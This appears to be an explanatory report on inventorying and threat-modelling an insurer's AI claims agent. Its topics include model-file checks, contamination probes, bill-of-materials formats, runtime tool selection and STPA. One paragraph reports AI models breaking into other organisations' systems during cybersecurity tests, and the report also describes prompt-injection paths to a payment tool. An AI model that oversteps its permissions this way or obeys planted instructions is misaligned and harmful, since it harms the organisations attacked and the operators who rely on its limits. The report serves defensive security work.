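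The team tried AIRS on a compressed version of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The loader accepted only file formats on an approved list and compared each file's hash with the expected value. It blocked an unsafe PyTorch file and a weights file in which the team had altered a single byte. These tests are narrow and have a clear right answer, but the first would be useful to the insurer because a loader that rejects pickle files would stop the malicious checkpoint in row 1 even if PyTorch had another undiscovered flaw.

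### What a probe on 30 items can show

Contamination is harder to test for. A model is contaminated if its training data included texts it should not have seen, such as benchmark questions. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data, so the AIRS probe ranks texts by the probability the model assigns to them.

The result is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated item ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. Nathanson and colleagues report a sample of 30 for one trial, in which the AUC was 0.646 with contamination and 0.512 for the control.

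A sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. If it had 15 contaminated and 15 clean items, a standard approximation gives the higher figure, 0.646, a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.85, which includes 0.5. With 30 of each, the interval would be about 0.51 to 0.79. In either case, the gap between 0.646 and 0.512 could easily be due to chance.

The trial also measured the share of contaminated items that the probe catches when it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The share was 50% with contamination and 26.7% for the control. A random ranking should catch about 5%, so the control's figure also suggests that the sample was too small.

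A separate test used OLMo-7B-Instruct and datasets that the team classed as inside or outside the model's training data. The probabilities for the two groups overlapped substantially, so Nathanson and colleagues treat the probe as a way to decide what to check next. A high result is a reason to repeat the test on more items, try another kind of probe and ask the publisher about the data, but a low result is not evidence that the data is clean.

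AIRS makes entries about a model easier to verify, but it leaves the problem from the OPAL pilot largely unsolved. It excludes tools, document stores and agents, so it cannot find the planted instruction's path to the payment tool. Nathanson and colleagues suggest later adding checks for whole systems, such as lists of permitted tool calls and tracking of untrusted data. The insurer also could not run AIRS on its hosted language model, because it does not have the model's files. For the image classifier, the insurer could reuse the file checks but not the probes, which are designed for text.

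### Does CycloneDX have room for the results?

Nathanson and colleagues also compared AIRS with two inventory standards in October 2025. Their table covers 26 of the 41 fields, of which nine have a counterpart in SPDX 3.0 and seven have one in CycloneDX 1.6. They conclude that CycloneDX is still mainly a format for software components.

The comparison's total of 7 out of 26 fields seems too low. It marks as missing five fields that cover a model's base model, evaluation datasets, benchmark results and quantization (the reduced precision of its weights), but the OWASP CycloneDX guide shows where to record all of these. Counting them would raise the total to 12. The guide dates from March 2026 and its examples use version 1.7, but it traces support for machine learning inventories back to version 1.5. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a match, since quantization goes into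 a general list of named properties instead of its own field.

The criticism is more convincing for test results. Nathanson and colleagues found that neither standard has an equivalent for a loader blocking a file or for the result of a backdoor probe. The insurer could keep such results in a separate file and cite it in the register's evidence column.

### Tools that an agent chooses while it runs

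Suppose the insurer lets the language model search a directory of outside tools and connect to any it needs. For a claim from abroad, the model finds a currency converter that no one at the insurer has heard of. The converter is not in the inventory, so the register has no row for it.

The converter may also add instructions to the agent's context. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that connected tool servers can do this during a task. It proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that would record each server's version, hash, permissions and last audit. That would help only with servers the insurer already knows about.

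An agent's powers can change while its model, code and libraries stay the same. It might get a password that gives wider access, a permanent memory or a weaker approval rule. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) call this authority drift and propose an inventory that records what an agent may do, including its permissions, its degree of autonomy and the actions that need human approval.

The test covered 13 open-source agents and 14 categories of risk. Inventories like an AIBOM had the fields needed to notice 20.9% of the applicable risks, compared with 100% for the researchers' own format, which is unsurprising because they designed it around such risks. The 20.9% is more informative, although it measures whether suitable fields exist, not whether anyone prevented an attack.

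A program also compared versions of these inventories and correctly identified all 33 changes that Dutta and Moharir had introduced, such as added tools and disabled logs. However, each change was in a declared field, so this check would miss the currency converter unless something recorded the connection.

Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing declared parts with what a program does as it runs, including function calls and network traffic. The insurer could compare the model's tool log with an approved list every day. This would reveal the converter only after the model had used it, so the insurer should block unapproved tools beforehand for anything that moves money or customer data. The insurer also needs adequate logs. Dutta and Moharir scored how well investigators could reconstruct an incident, and the agents that search documents averaged only 21 out of 100.

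Approval at the start of a task may not be enough either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that an agent may check a permission at step one and act on it at step five, and that agent software rarely checks again. If the insurer withdrew approval for a tool between those steps, the model might still use the tool. The register should therefore have a row for the model's power to choose tools, with the list of approved tools as its version and a permission check at every call as its treatment.

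### Harm without an outside attacker

A customer reports hail damage online and, after hearing nothing for a week, reports it again by telephone. The two reports get different claim numbers. The language model classifies both as valid and requests a payment for each. The tool checks that neither claim number has been paid before. A different handler releases each payment, and the insurer pays twice for the same damage.

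Each part has followed its rules and nobody has attacked the system, so no ATLAS technique fits, as with row 6 of the register. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of threats to agents, separates attacks by outsiders from flaws inside the agent and from harm that arises as the agent interacts with its surroundings. A register built from ATLAS alone would mostly cover the attacks by outsiders.

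Safety engineers have a method for the rest, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains why breaking a complex system into components is not enough: some of its properties emerge only when the components interact. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that every AI in a system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Applied to the claims system, the method would go roughly as follows:

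1. The team names a loss, such as money paid on an invalid claim, and the states that could lead to it.
2. It draws who or what controls each action. The model requests payments, handlers release them, and the tool sends the money.
3. It asks when each action would be unsafe. A payment request is unsafe if the insurer has already paid for the same damage.
4. It turns the answer into a rule. Before paying, the tool must compare the vehicle, the date and the type of damage as well as the claim number.

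The resulting row doesn't need an attacker or an ATLAS identifier. Its component column would list the model, the handlers and the tool, because the rule depends on all three.

A model can also take harmful actions that its operator never requested. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Many ATLAS techniques could describe the steps of such a break-in, but a team whose register considers only outside attackers has no reason to look for them. The insurer could treat the language model as another possible attacker and record what its permissions would let it do. The model could use its present tool to request false payments. If it could also open network connections or run code, the list would be much longer.

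### What practitioners said

To test how much existing methods find in practice, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods designed for AI (the AI-as-a-Service framework, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI) to the business intelligence system described earlier. They then compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications. Nine of the list's ten categories applied to the system.

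| OWASP category | Found by |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI |
| Sensitive information disclosure | All three |
| Data and model poisoning | All three |
| Unbounded consumption | All three |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | None |

Several of the missed categories depend on something outside the model, such as its tools (excessive agency) or the program that receives its output (improper output handling). The supply chain result is more surprising, because ThreatFinderAI draws on ATLAS, which includes a technique for supply chain compromise. The diagrams probably had nothing to attach it to, since Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that none of the methods has symbols for things like outside libraries and container images. The researchers also examined only the processes that use generative AI and the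 data flows around them, so they may have missed some threats.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software, scored highest on every question. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology, such as employees who rely too much on a model's output.

The team considered prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information the most valuable findings, because the system reads external e-mails and holds customer data. One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and doubted that the team alone would have noticed the risk of leaks through cloud services.

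When asked what would make them adopt such a method, participants named checklists, short training sessions, clear ownership and a link to the system where they already track their work. One wrote that templates would make it "so much easier."

These are first impressions from one company. The participants had not applied the methods themselves, and the researchers decided which threats matched which OWASP categories. The requests are still plausible, and they affect how a team should add paths to its register. A developer is more likely to deal with the planted document if the path is filed as a ticket with a named owner and a specific step to block than if it appears only as a line on a diagram.
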